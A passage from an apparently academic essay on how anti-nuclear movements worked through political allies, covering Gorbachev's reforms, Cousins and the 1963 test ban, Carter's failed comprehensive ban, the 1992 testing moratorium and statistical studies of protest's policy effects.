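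A policy that rests on one person's decision can also disappear quickly when that person leaves or changes their mind. Gorbachev ended the test moratorium as easily as he had begun it. In 1993 Russia abandoned the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Gorbachev's treaties were harder to undo, and the INF Treaty lasted more than 27 years after he left office. Reversal is therefore most likely when a leader makes a promise alone and never turns it into an agreement or a law.

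The opening of Soviet politics weakened campaigners who depended on private access to the leader, but it gave ordinary citizens a power they had not had before. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a mass movement against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan, and by the following spring Moscow was planning to close the test site there. Such a movement could hardly have existed five years earlier.

### Economic strain and other explanations

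Evangelista's critics think he and others overrate ideas. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet economy was under much more pressure than earlier scholars had assumed, and that new ideas largely reflected this pressure. They pay special attention to hardliners, who faced the same economic facts but resisted the new ideas. If hardliners also came to accept a retreat, the economy probably mattered more than the ideas.

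Zubok's account gives them some support, since conservatives such as Yegor Ligachev and Andrei Gromyko backed disarmament. Gorbachev told colleagues before Reykjavik that in another round of the arms race "we are at the limit of our capabilities". Economic strain explains the troop cuts best, because a large army is expensive and the budget was in serious trouble by the end of 1988. It does not explain the test moratorium well, since that probably saved little money, or the decision to let in foreign seismologists. It also doesn't explain why hardliners who accepted disarmament in general fought over inspections and the SS-23.

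A related explanation is Reagan's military build-up. The American missiles in Western Europe clearly affected the INF decision. They could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet Union could remove them only by giving up its own. But if Gorbachev had been acting out of fear of SDI, he would probably have kept the one condition that might have limited it. And earlier Soviet leaders had responded to the same build-up by walking out of the missile talks in 1983. American pressure doesn't explain the moratorium either, because Washington wanted to keep testing and would not join it.

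The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 came too late to explain the start of the moratorium or Velikhov's offer in Copenhagen. Evangelista thinks it probably influenced Gorbachev's decision to extend the moratorium, and Zubok argues that it discredited secrecy and made nuclear disarmament a moral question for Soviet leaders. Chernobyl therefore helps to explain why they accepted inspections. But Gorbachev still insisted on the Reykjavik package six months after the accident, so Chernobyl alone can't explain the INF decision.

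Generational change made all three decisions easier. Dmitry Ustinov, the powerful defence minister, died in December 1984, and Gorbachev soon promoted people who had not spent their careers building the arsenal. This helps explain why ideas that had circulated in Moscow since 1982 got a hearing after 1985, but not which ideas the new leaders chose. Age was also a poor guide to people's views, since Gromyko, who had served under Stalin, supported disarmament too.

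Zubok puts most weight on Gorbachev's character and his wish to reform the country. He describes Gorbachev as a utopian who sincerely hated nuclear weapons and would accept unequal cuts that a more ordinary leader would have refused. This is convincing for the SS-23 and the speech at the UN. It is less convincing for the moratorium, because Zubok thinks Gorbachev began to form his new view of security only after the Geneva summit of November 1985, three months after he stopped the tests. Character also can't explain why Gorbachev insisted on the package in October 1986 and dropped it in February 1987. The most likely causes of that change are the failure at Reykjavik and the advice he received afterwards.

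Without the Western contacts, Gorbachev would very likely still have sought arms cuts and a smaller army. But American seismologists probably would not have been in Kazakhstan in 1986, and the 1988 withdrawals might have done less to reduce NATO's fear of a surprise attack.

### The contacts after 1991

One joint venture, an international foundation that Velikhov created in Moscow in 1987, failed before the Soviet Union collapsed. Its board included Sakharov and several prominent Americans. The Americans left after a couple of years because they believed that one of its managers was corrupt and Velikhov would not dismiss him.

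Other contacts continued, but they depended less on a single leader. From 1990 to 1993 Cochran, von Hippel and a Soviet diplomat, Sergei Kortunov, ran workshops with scientists from the weapons laboratories. At one in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff proposed to a Soviet atomic energy official that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The two governments later agreed to the plan. By 2013 the programme had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. The proposal appealed to officials who needed money and wanted to keep the material off the black market, whether or not they believed in disarmament.

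Some of Gorbachev's advisers kept their positions under his successors. Kokoshin became a deputy defence minister under Boris Yeltsin. Velikhov persuaded Yeltsin not to privatise his research institute and later chaired a civic advisory body under Vladimir Putin. But neither had the access to a sympathetic leader that Velikhov had used in 1986. Evangelista notes that influence had meanwhile shifted to the American side of the network. In 1993 Cochran, von Hippel and Christopher Paine, a former congressional aide who had attended the 1986 Moscow workshop, helped persuade the Clinton administration not to resume nuclear testing.

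## Test bans under Kennedy, Carter and the first President Bush

Campaigners had been asking for an end to nuclear testing for more than 35 years when the Clinton administration decided in 1993 not to resume it. Their demand changed little in that time, so it is useful for comparing the leaders who dealt with it. John F. Kennedy wanted a complete ban but got a partial one. Jimmy Carter also wanted a complete ban, but retreated under pressure from his own officials. George H. W. Bush wanted to keep testing, but Congress stopped him by attaching a moratorium to a spending bill.

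### Norman Cousins as go-between

At the end of 1962 the American and Soviet governments both said they favoured a test ban, but they disagreed about how to check compliance. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), American officials wanted to inspect a few suspicious sites each year because they thought seismic signals alone could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet government thought each country's own instruments were enough.

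Norman Cousins, editor of the national magazine *Saturday Review*, was co-chairman of SANE and had written its first newspaper advertisement. Wittner describes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* how Cousins became a messenger between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins visited Kennedy in November 1962, before the trip, and asked whether he could carry a message. Kennedy wanted him to convince Khrushchev that the United States sought peaceful relations and that a test ban would be an important step towards them. Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban.

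This letter can't quite have been the first direct communication between the leaders since the Cuban missile crisis, although Wittner calls it that. Kuznick (2023), in *Norman Cousins*, quotes an earlier appeal in which Khrushchev responded to the crisis by proposing an end to all nuclear tests. Kennedy had answered without much enthusiasm, and the exchange had stalled until Cousins's visit revived it.

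The test-ban talks soon stalled again over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept between two and four a year, and he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to allow two or three. When Kennedy then asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing Kennedy to insist on at least five or six. In March 1963 Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins and asked him to go back to Khrushchev. The following month Cousins argued with Khrushchev for six hours at his country house, until Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was up to Kennedy.

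Cousins urged Kennedy to make his next move a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and on 1 June he submitted a 16-page draft. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, used some of its language. Kuznick says that the CIA, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs had no part in writing the speech, and one of Kennedy's aides later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed one like it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He announced that high-level talks would begin in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

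The American and British governments also dealt with Khrushchev directly, and the Arms Control Association records that he accepted their April proposal to send senior negotiators to Moscow. On 2 July he withdrew his offer of inspections but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Such a ban needed no inspections, so the three governments could finish it within weeks. Cousins had helped to calm Khrushchev but had no authority to settle the dispute about inspections, which the governments left unresolved. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and overlooked but says he played only a small part.

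Kennedy already favored a test ban without any persuasion from Cousins. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified papers, shows that his main concern was the spread of nuclear weapons. During the 1960 campaign, he had predicted that as many as 20 more countries might have them by the end of 1964. Cousins gave Kennedy a way to reach Khrushchev without going through administration officials, many of whom were less willing to pursue a ban.

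### What Kennedy promised the Senate

Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to help get the administration's treaty through the Senate. Cousins, a leader of the protest movement, did most of the planning and ran the publicity campaign. He met congressional leaders and White House officials, and debated Edward Teller on television.

The Joint Chiefs were the other group that Kennedy had to win over. On a tape released by the John F. Kennedy Library (2007), he discusses their opposition with other officials. By 12 August the Chiefs had prepared a statement that noted their concerns but supported ratification, according to the State Department's *August 1963*. Their support depended on safeguards, and Kennedy set these out, with other promises, in a letter to the two party leaders in the Senate (Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's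 Views*). He promised that the United States would:

- carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently", with the money, staff and equipment it required
- stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- improve its ability to detect violations
- keep strong weapons laboratories working on new weapons.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed. Kennedy may have promised more than he had to, but he could not have known the margin in advance, and the Chiefs could easily have turned more than 14 senators by testifying against the treaty.

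The promise about underground tests mattered most. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some of them with weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison makes the treaty look worse than it was, because the earlier period includes a moratorium that lasted from the autumn of 1958 to the late summer of 1961. After testing resumed, the United States set off nearly 100 nuclear explosions in 1962, compared with roughly 40 to 55 a year from 1964 to 1969. The treaty gave testing a secure place in policy, though it did not make tests more frequent than they had been just before. The National Security Archive observes that underground tests became "a routine event". By the time testing ended in 1992, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests,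 about 800 of them underground.

The treaty ended most of the fallout that protesters had feared, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. It did less to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which was Kennedy's own aim. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would slow the spread less than a complete ban. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

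### The decline of protest after 1963

Public concern fell quickly. Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded.

Boyer considers two common explanations and finds them insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numb themselves to a threat too large to face, and some activists blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both of these were present when protest was strong as well as when it was weak, so neither can explain the change. Boyer gives five causes of his own:

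1. The risk seemed smaller. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with Moscow really had improved.
2. The danger was harder to see. Tests took place underground, the government played down civil defence, and novels and films about nuclear war became rarer.
3. Nuclear power, which expanded in the 1960s, gave people hopeful things to associate with the atom.
4. Strategy became a subject for specialists, and their theory of deterrence made large arsenals seem a way to prevent war.
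5. The Vietnam War and the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, took up activists' energy.

The treaty contributed directly to the first two. Vietnam better explains why the movement did not recover than why it first declined, since the Student Peace Union had collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965. In the autumn of 1963, when American involvement in Vietnam was still fairly small, a University of Wisconsin student group founded to oppose testing and the arms race dropped both subjects to organise a rally about Vietnam. The treaty had probably made that change easier.

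The treaty reassured even people who distrusted the government. Soon after it was announced, Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the New Left, wrote a manifesto that cited the treaty as evidence that the administration wanted to avoid a general nuclear war and understood that this required agreements with Moscow. In a clear case of demobilisation, the organisation concluded that radicals should concentrate on other parts of American foreign policy.

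SANE was badly placed to keep the issue alive. It had relied on famous sponsors and access to politicians, and had given its student branch little independence. In 1960, after Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harbouring communists, it barred them from membership and revoked the charter of its New York committee. The student branch broke away. SANE's caution probably helped make Cousins acceptable as a presidential messenger, but it left the organisation with few young activists to continue the work after 1963. When its board met in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Cousins resigned in 1967, and two years later SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

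The movement also lost its ally when Kennedy died two months after the Senate vote. He had told friends that he would conclude another arms control agreement. Burr finds that Lyndon Johnson had little interest in a complete test ban beyond its value for public relations. The Pentagon opposed one because it wanted to test warheads for missiles that could each strike several targets. In 1974 Richard Nixon signed a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, at least ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

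### Carter's retreat

Carter came to office with a stronger public commitment to a test ban than Kennedy had made. In May 1976, as a candidate, he told an audience at the United Nations that the two superpowers should halt all nuclear explosions for five years. Four days after his inauguration he called for an immediate and complete end to testing. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a student thesis based on declassified files, traces the negotiations that followed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied favourably within two weeks. The hardest early issue was "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for projects such as digging canals, and which American officials feared could conceal weapons tests. Brezhnev made a concession on this in November 1977. By the end of the year American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty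 that would last indefinitely.

Carter's own officials were further from agreement. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought a complete ban had no chance. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that a ban was not in the country's interest at that time, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The directors of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, took the same view, as did James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, whose department was responsible for testing.

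During 1978 opponents of a test ban shifted their main argument from verification to reliability. They had said that the Soviet Union might cheat, and now they also said that, without tests, nobody could be sure ageing American warheads would still work. Kincade noted the shift in *Banning nuclear tests*, an article on the administration's "cold feet". The new argument was much harder to answer. Soviet negotiators could reduce the fear of cheating by accepting more monitoring, as they were doing, but they could offer nothing on the condition of American warheads. The leading experts on that subject were the people who built the warheads and wanted to continue testing them.

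Carter gave way in stages. Brzezinski's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (1978), a presidential directive of 20 May, set out a new position that the treaty would last at most five years, the length Carter had proposed as a candidate. The lab directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs objected that he had left them out of the decision, and they pressed for further concessions.

The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows the argument continuing in the White House on 12 June. Carter had already ruled out kiloton tests, so officials discussed explosions equivalent to between a few pounds and a few hundred tons of high explosive. Schlesinger said that if kiloton tests were impossible, what mattered for maintaining American capabilities was whether the treaty lasted three years or five. A White House official replied that Carter could decide whether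 to reopen the matter. Around the same time Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned Carter that the United States would not want other countries to conduct experiments of hundreds of tons, and recommended a limit of a few pounds or slightly more. By September Carter favoured a three-year treaty.

These concessions won little support. That autumn Schlesinger still warned of technical risks and a confrontation with Congress. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wanted to explore a treaty that would permit small tests indefinitely. Schlesinger, Brown and Brzezinski also feared that a fight over testing would lose votes for SALT II. Unlike Kennedy, who made large promises to the military but got the Chiefs' public support for a finished treaty in return, Carter weakened his treaty before it was finished and got no promises from his opponents.

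### Did the laboratory directors turn Carter around?

Agnew later claimed much of the credit. In an interview with Los Alamos Science around the start of Reagan's presidency, he recalled that Schlesinger had arranged for him and Batzel to see Carter for almost two hours. He had "no question" that they "turned Carter around" and kept him from introducing the test ban he had been planning.

The documents contradict the strong form of this claim. Carter had introduced the ban in early 1977, and his negotiators had nearly finished the text before the laboratories' campaign had its main effect. The interview does not date the meeting. If it took place before the May 1978 decision, the directors' complaint about being left out is odd. If it took place afterwards, Carter had already abandoned the indefinite treaty. He also kept pursuing a ban after he accepted a three-year treaty. In September 1978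 he told Brzezinski that he was inclined to conclude the test ban together with SALT II. In a handwritten note he gave Brezhnev before signing SALT II in June 1979, he wrote that the two countries must conclude a comprehensive ban, "with or without Britain" (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*).

A weaker version of Agnew's claim is probably true. Burr links both the shorter term and the exception for small experiments to objections from the directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs, although he could not find the papers that record those decisions. Leonard also blames opposition inside the government for Carter's changes, and says the changes made Soviet and Indian leaders trust Carter less. The delay may have done more harm than the changes. Once Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the Senate was not going to approve any agreement with Moscow. Herbert York,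 the American test ban negotiator, said that "all was lost".

Carter's other aims also hindered his pursuit of a test ban. In January 1979 he privately offered to help the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping move China's nuclear tests underground. He wanted to end Chinese fallout and improve relations with Beijing, but he was offering to assist one country's testing programme while asking two others to give theirs up. The State Department learned of the offer only weeks later and had to work out how to limit the damage.

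Hardly anyone outside government was pressing Carter to hold firm. Boyer quotes a sociologist who concluded from a study of students in 1973 that the atom bomb was "a dead issue", and protest was only beginning to revive when Carter left office. Kennedy had been able to send Cousins to debate Teller on television. In 1978 Carter had no well-known citizens' campaign that could challenge the laboratories' claims in public or make a retreat embarrassing. Such a campaign would have given Carter a reason to resist, though it might not have saved the treaty, which would still have had to compete with SALT II for senators' votes.

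### The 1992 amendment

Test ban supporters in Congress became more active after the Soviet moratorium of 1985, but neither Reagan nor Bush would join it. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and France had both suspended testing. Mark Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the freeze resolution a decade earlier, worked with two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine. As majority leader, Mitchell had considerable control over what the Senate voted on.

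The three senators put their moratorium into the annual bill that funded energy and water projects. Von Hippel and Kurokawa describe most of the moratorium's terms. After a nine-month halt, the government could carry out up to 15 more tests by 30 September 1996, but only to check repairs to specific warheads with safety or reliability problems. After that date, the United States could not test unless another country did.

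Bush opposed the restrictions but signed the bill a month before the presidential election. He could not veto the moratorium without vetoing the whole bill, which also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in his home state of Texas.

The 1992 law's exception for 15 tests worked against the laboratories, although it looked like a concession to them. In 1978 they had only needed to create general doubt about whether old warheads would remain reliable. Now they had to name a warhead, identify the problem and show that a test would help to fix it, and they could not do this convincingly. A participant in the Clinton administration's classified discussions in 1993, whose recollections PBS published, found that there were no "problems to be fixed". The laboratories' supporters also argued that the Senate might reject a comprehensive treaty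 unless these tests took place first.

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary decided against testing, and Clinton extended the moratorium and used none of the 15 tests. As in 1963, the laboratories received something in return. The government began an expensive programme, stockpile stewardship, to maintain warheads and keep weapons scientists employed through computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. The movement found this concession easier to accept than Kennedy's because it funded an alternative to testing.

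### The Senate's refusal and American policy in 2026

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including the United States, ratify it. In 1999 conservative Republicans led by Jesse Helms forced a Senate vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty. It failed by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Burr describes the laboratories' support as lukewarm at best, and senators raised the same doubts about cheating and weapon reliability that had hindered Carter's treaty.

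By then the 1992 law's ban on American nuclear tests had also ended. Under the law, a foreign test lifted the ban, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Clinton and his successors continued the moratorium, but only as presidential policy.

That policy is now less certain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. The Senate has still not approved the 1996 treaty. A president who wanted to resume underground testing in late 2026 would need money and time to prepare a site, but would not need Congress to repeal the 1992 law. The main treaty limit still in force is Nixon's 150-kiloton cap.

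### Goodwill and majorities

The votes show why a hostile president proved easier to overcome in 1992 than a hostile third of the Senate did in 1999:

| Year | Chamber and question | Vote | Two thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Senate: approve the partial test ban | 80–19 | 66 |
| 1992 | Senate: testing moratorium | 55–40 | 64 |
| 1992 | House: testing moratorium | 224–151 | 250 |
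| 1999 | Senate: approve the comprehensive ban | 48–51 | 66 |

Neither majority in 1992 was large enough to approve a treaty or override a veto. If Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell had offered the moratorium as a separate bill, Bush could have vetoed it, and the veto would probably have held. Because they attached it to a bill with money he wanted, an ordinary majority could decide the question. The senators' leverage through that bill did more to stop American tests than Carter's sincere support had.

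Congress can use a spending bill to refuse to fund American tests, but it can't negotiate with another government. Only Kennedy and his diplomats could have secured Khrushchev's agreement to the 1963 treaty, which is still in force, while the 1992 prohibition ended when two other countries tested. The senators also had the advantage of acting after the Cold War. The Senate had refused to back a halt in 1986, and the same amendment would very likely have failed in Carter's time too.

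The 1992 law also left the president considerable discretion. If Bush had won re-election that November, he could have tried to use the 15 permitted tests, and the laboratories would have had a receptive administration to make their case to.

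## What allies added across the nuclear cases

Sincere support from a president led to a treaty in 1963 and to nothing in 1980, while in 1992 three senators halted American nuclear tests against a president's wishes. An ally's convictions therefore explain only part of what a movement gets. Six allies, or groups of allies, compare as follows:

| Ally | Earlier belief | Pressure | Could decide alone | Delivered | Conceded | How long it lasted |
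|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Favoured a test ban, mainly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons | Fear of fallout, opinion abroad, the Cuban missile crisis | Pausing tests and opening talks | Partial test ban | Vigorous underground testing, strong weapons laboratories | Still in force |
| Carter, 1977–80 | Wanted a complete test ban | Laboratories and Pentagon against it, little protest for it | The American negotiating position | Most of a treaty text | An indefinite term, a ban on the smallest explosions | No treaty |
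| Freeze sponsors in Congress, 1982–83 | Hatfield had proposed a halt in 1979 | Constituents and local referendums | Introducing a resolution | A non-binding House resolution | Clauses that allowed new weapons | Never became law |
| Reagan, 1981–88 | Had wanted abolition since 1945 | Protest in Europe and at home, doubts in Congress about the MX | Opening talks and making offers | INF Treaty, talks on long-range weapons | The American missiles in Europe, but not SDI | INF Treaty until 2019, limits on long-range weapons until February 2026 |
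| Gorbachev, 1985–91 | Formed much of his view of security in office | Economic strain, American missiles in Europe | Nearly everything on the Soviet side | Test moratorium, INF Treaty, troop cuts | Larger cuts than the other side, inspections | Moratorium 18 months, INF Treaty until 2019 |
| Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell, 1992 | Hatfield had backed limits for over a decade | End of the Cold War, Russian and French halts to testing | Proposing an amendment | A binding halt to American tests | Up to 15 more tests, which Clinton never used | Legal ban until 1998, then presidential policy |

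None of these allies delivered everything protesters had asked for. Their beliefs mainly affected what they proposed. Whether a proposal became binding depended on whose consent they needed and what they could offer for it. Kennedy and the three senators had something to trade, while Carter made concessions without getting anything in return. Gorbachev needed the least consent at home and changed policy fastest.

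### How long the gains lasted

The 1963 treaty has lasted 63 years, longer than any other agreement in the table, and it required little of the governments that signed it. The INF Treaty lasted more than 31 years, from its signing in December 1987 until the United States withdrew in 2019. Both sides destroyed missiles under it, but no treaty now stops either country from building new ones.

The talks on long-range weapons that Reagan proposed in 1982 led to START I in 1991 and, after it expired, to New START in 2010. New START's fixed term ended on 5 February 2026, so neither country had to withdraw for its limits to lapse. Keeping them in force would have required a new agreement.

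All three treaties lasted many years after the leaders who signed them were gone. The 1992 law, which had an exception for foreign tests, was in force for less than six years, and Gorbachev's unilateral moratorium lasted eighteen months. Gains were therefore safest in treaties, though six cases are too few to establish a rule. Governments may also have kept these treaties for so long because they gave up little by complying.

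Institutions can preserve a gain too. Meyer's example is the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the US government made independent in 1961 under various political pressures. Its staff kept arms control on the government's internal agenda when the public had lost interest. The State Department reabsorbed the agency at the end of the 1990s.

### Testing protest, allies and public opinion together

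Case histories can't easily show whether a movement, its allies and public opinion each have an effect on their own or only in combination. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, tested this by comparing the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States between 1975 and 1995. He uses "antinuclear" to mean opposition to nuclear power, so the freeze campaign falls under the peace movement.

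His measures were these:

- **Protest:** the yearly number of demonstrations, blockades and similar events in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He left out lobbying and other conventional action from the main analysis.
- **Allies:** the Democratic share of seats in Congress and, separately, politicians' public statements in favour of each movement's aims.
- **Public opinion:** the share of people in polls who wanted more spending on the environment, opposed new nuclear plants or thought defence spending too high.
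- **Policy:** federal and state spending on the environment, nuclear power's share of electricity, construction permits for nuclear plants, and defence's share of federal spending.

Giugni then tested whether protest in one year was associated with a policy change the next. He tested protest alone, protest that first influenced allies or public opinion, and protest that coincided with the presence of allies or favourable public opinion. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a very close one. He counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time.

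Protest alone had no significant effect in the direction any of the movements wanted, but two of them did better when protest coincided with support from politicians or the public. When ecology protest coincided with supportive statements by politicians, federal environmental spending tended to rise (0.48), and the relationship was stronger when public opinion was also favourable (0.66). Protest against nuclear power was associated with lower nuclear output when public opinion was favourable (−0.49), while allies seemed to add little.

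Giugni found no combination that helped the peace movement. More peace protest was associated with more sympathetic statements by politicians (0.45), but those statements had almost no relationship with defence spending (0.09). For all three movements, larger membership of movement organisations was also associated with more supportive statements, again without a measurable effect on policy. Co-optation would produce this pattern, but so could politicians making such statements sincerely and failing to act on them.

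Giugni's 2004 book extended the analysis to Italy and Switzerland, with protest reports from the Corriere della Sera and the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, as the University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change* explains. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, summarise the book's results. The countries where he found an effect were these, with "weak" marking results that were significant only at the one-in-ten level:

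| Movement | Protest alone | Protest and allies | Protest and opinion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Switzerland (weak) | US, Switzerland (weak) | Switzerland | US, Switzerland |
| Against nuclear power | Italy | Italy | US (weak) | US (weak) |
| Peace | None | None | None | None |

He had no polls on the environment or nuclear power for Italy, or on military spending for Switzerland, so some of the gaps exist only because he could not run the test.

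### What the peace result can and cannot support

Giugni's result for peace movements is weak evidence against the claim that the freeze campaign affected Reagan's policy, because defence spending is a poor measure of what the campaign wanted. A treaty that removed a whole class of missiles might hardly change the defence budget, most of which pays for other things. A test that looks for effects one year later would also miss the INF Treaty, which came five years after the largest freeze rally.

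Causation could also run the other way, because military build-ups provoke peace protest. A build-up takes several years, so spending would keep rising after the protest even if the protest slowed it down. One reviewer of the 2004 book *Social Protest and Policy Change* argued more broadly that whatever provokes a movement also changes public opinion and puts pressure on institutions directly. The reviewer's example was the protest against the Vietnam War, which is hard to connect with yearly spending or casualties but contributed to the end of conscription and to stricter conditions for sending American troops abroad.

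The statistics are also fragile. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each test, too few to control for other causes. He argued that controls usually weaken such relationships, so leaving them out made the movements look more effective. That may not hold here, because a build-up that raised both spending and protest could hide a real restraining effect of protest on spending. Of his 25 tests of the combinations, six were significant, one of them in the wrong direction, and we would expect two or three by chance alone.

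In their 2009 article, Giugni and Yamasaki re-examined the three countries with a method that looks for combinations of conditions. They divided the data into 30 periods of unusually strong or weak protest and allowed longer lags. Their case data give these counts:

| Policy area | Periods of strong protest with policy change | Quiet periods with policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
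| Nuclear power | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Military | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |

They concluded that protest was never enough by itself. But the three environmental changes all came when the movement's parliamentary allies were weak, which suggests that a movement doesn't always need a strong ally already in place. Allies can also appear later. In Italy, most parties supported nuclear power until the Chernobyl accident in 1986, then changed sides as protest grew and a referendum approached.

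The evidence on allies is less reliable than this summary suggests. Giugni and Yamasaki count the two Italian successes as cases with weak allies when they compare movements, but as cases with strong allies when they compare countries. A conclusion about whether movements need allies shouldn't depend on which comparison is used.

### Matching tactics to the government in power

The sociologist Edwin Amenta and others developed the political mediation model, in which no tactic works everywhere. A movement first needs many committed members and a believable case. It then has to make officials see some benefit in helping it or some harm in refusing. A modest show of support may be enough if the governing party and the relevant officials are friendly. If they are hostile, the movement needs what Amenta calls assertive action, which threatens something politicians value, usually their seats. Examples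 are campaigning against opponents at elections and putting a measure directly to voters.

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) lists five things that a movement with far-reaching aims probably needs in the United States: a favourable party in power, a place on the political agenda, strong organisation, credible arguments and a plausible way to reward friends and punish opponents. In 1983 the freeze campaign had a place on the agenda, strong organisation and arguments that most voters accepted. But it faced a hostile president and Senate, and had little power to punish House members who voted for both the freeze and the MX.

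The same review covers 45 articles from 2001 to 2009 that examined 54 movements or organisations. Amenta and colleagues judged the influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in 3 and negative in 1. In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on other conditions, most often which party was in power. These figures probably overstate the influence of movements in general, because researchers mostly study the largest ones. Only two of the 54 were antiwar movements; one had weak influence and the other had none.

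In *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, Amenta and Elliott tested the model on old-age pensions in the 48 American states of the 1930s and 1940s. The main pension movement, the Townsend Plan, had about 1.5 million members in early 1936 and endorsed candidates for Congress. Seventeen states began with generous pensions. Some, such as Utah and Washington, had Democratic governments and capable state agencies. Others, including California and Oregon, lacked firm Democratic control but had a large movement that intervened in elections. Each route accounted for about half of the generous states that the analysis could explain.

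By the late 1940s, 11 of the 17 were still generous, and in the formal analysis those that stayed generous usually still had an organised movement behind the pensions. This is the best evidence that a movement needs to keep working after it wins. But pensions are an easier case than nuclear weapons, because they had millions of obvious beneficiaries and did not need any foreign government's agreement.

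To fit the nuclear cases, the model needs to allow for divided governments. It mostly treats a government as friendly or unfriendly, but Carter was friendly while his energy secretary and laboratory directors were not, and in 1992 a friendly Congress faced an unfriendly president. A campaign that considers only the leader may choose tactics that are too gentle. Carter's sympathy, for example, could make a public campaign against his laboratories seem less urgent than it was. The model also assumes a democracy, so it explains little about Gorbachev, whom foreign scientists influenced through private access.

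Political parties can also be allies, but Democrats and Republicans have responded differently to antinuclear protest. Heaney (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, coded the nuclear passages in 40 party platforms and counted New York Times articles on antinuclear protest. Heavier coverage in the year before an election was associated with a more antinuclear Democratic platform, but not with a more antinuclear Republican one. Coverage was about 22 points higher under Republican presidents, on an index that averaged 17. This fits Meyer's finding that activists reach the widest public when policy looks hostile.

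Heaney presents these results as associations, not proof of cause. The 1984 Democratic platform, which followed the freeze campaign, was unusually antinuclear and may account for much of the pattern. The platform was also only a set of promises, and the Democrats lost that election.

### Five ways that dependence on an ally failed

1. **The ally leaves office.** When Gorbachev lost power in December 1991, the scientists who had reached him through Velikhov lost their access to the top.
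2. **The ally weakens the demand.** The senators' freeze resolution left the timing of Forsberg's halt to the two governments, and the House then weakened it further.
3. **The ally pays opponents for their consent.** Kennedy won support for the 1963 treaty by promising underground tests, which went on for another 29 years.
4. **The ally wants the same end by other means.** Reagan hoped to reach abolition through an arms build-up and missile defence, and at Reykjavik he chose SDI over an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons.
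5. **The ally's support sends activists home.** The 1963 treaty reassured Students for a Democratic Society, which advised radicals to turn to other parts of foreign policy.

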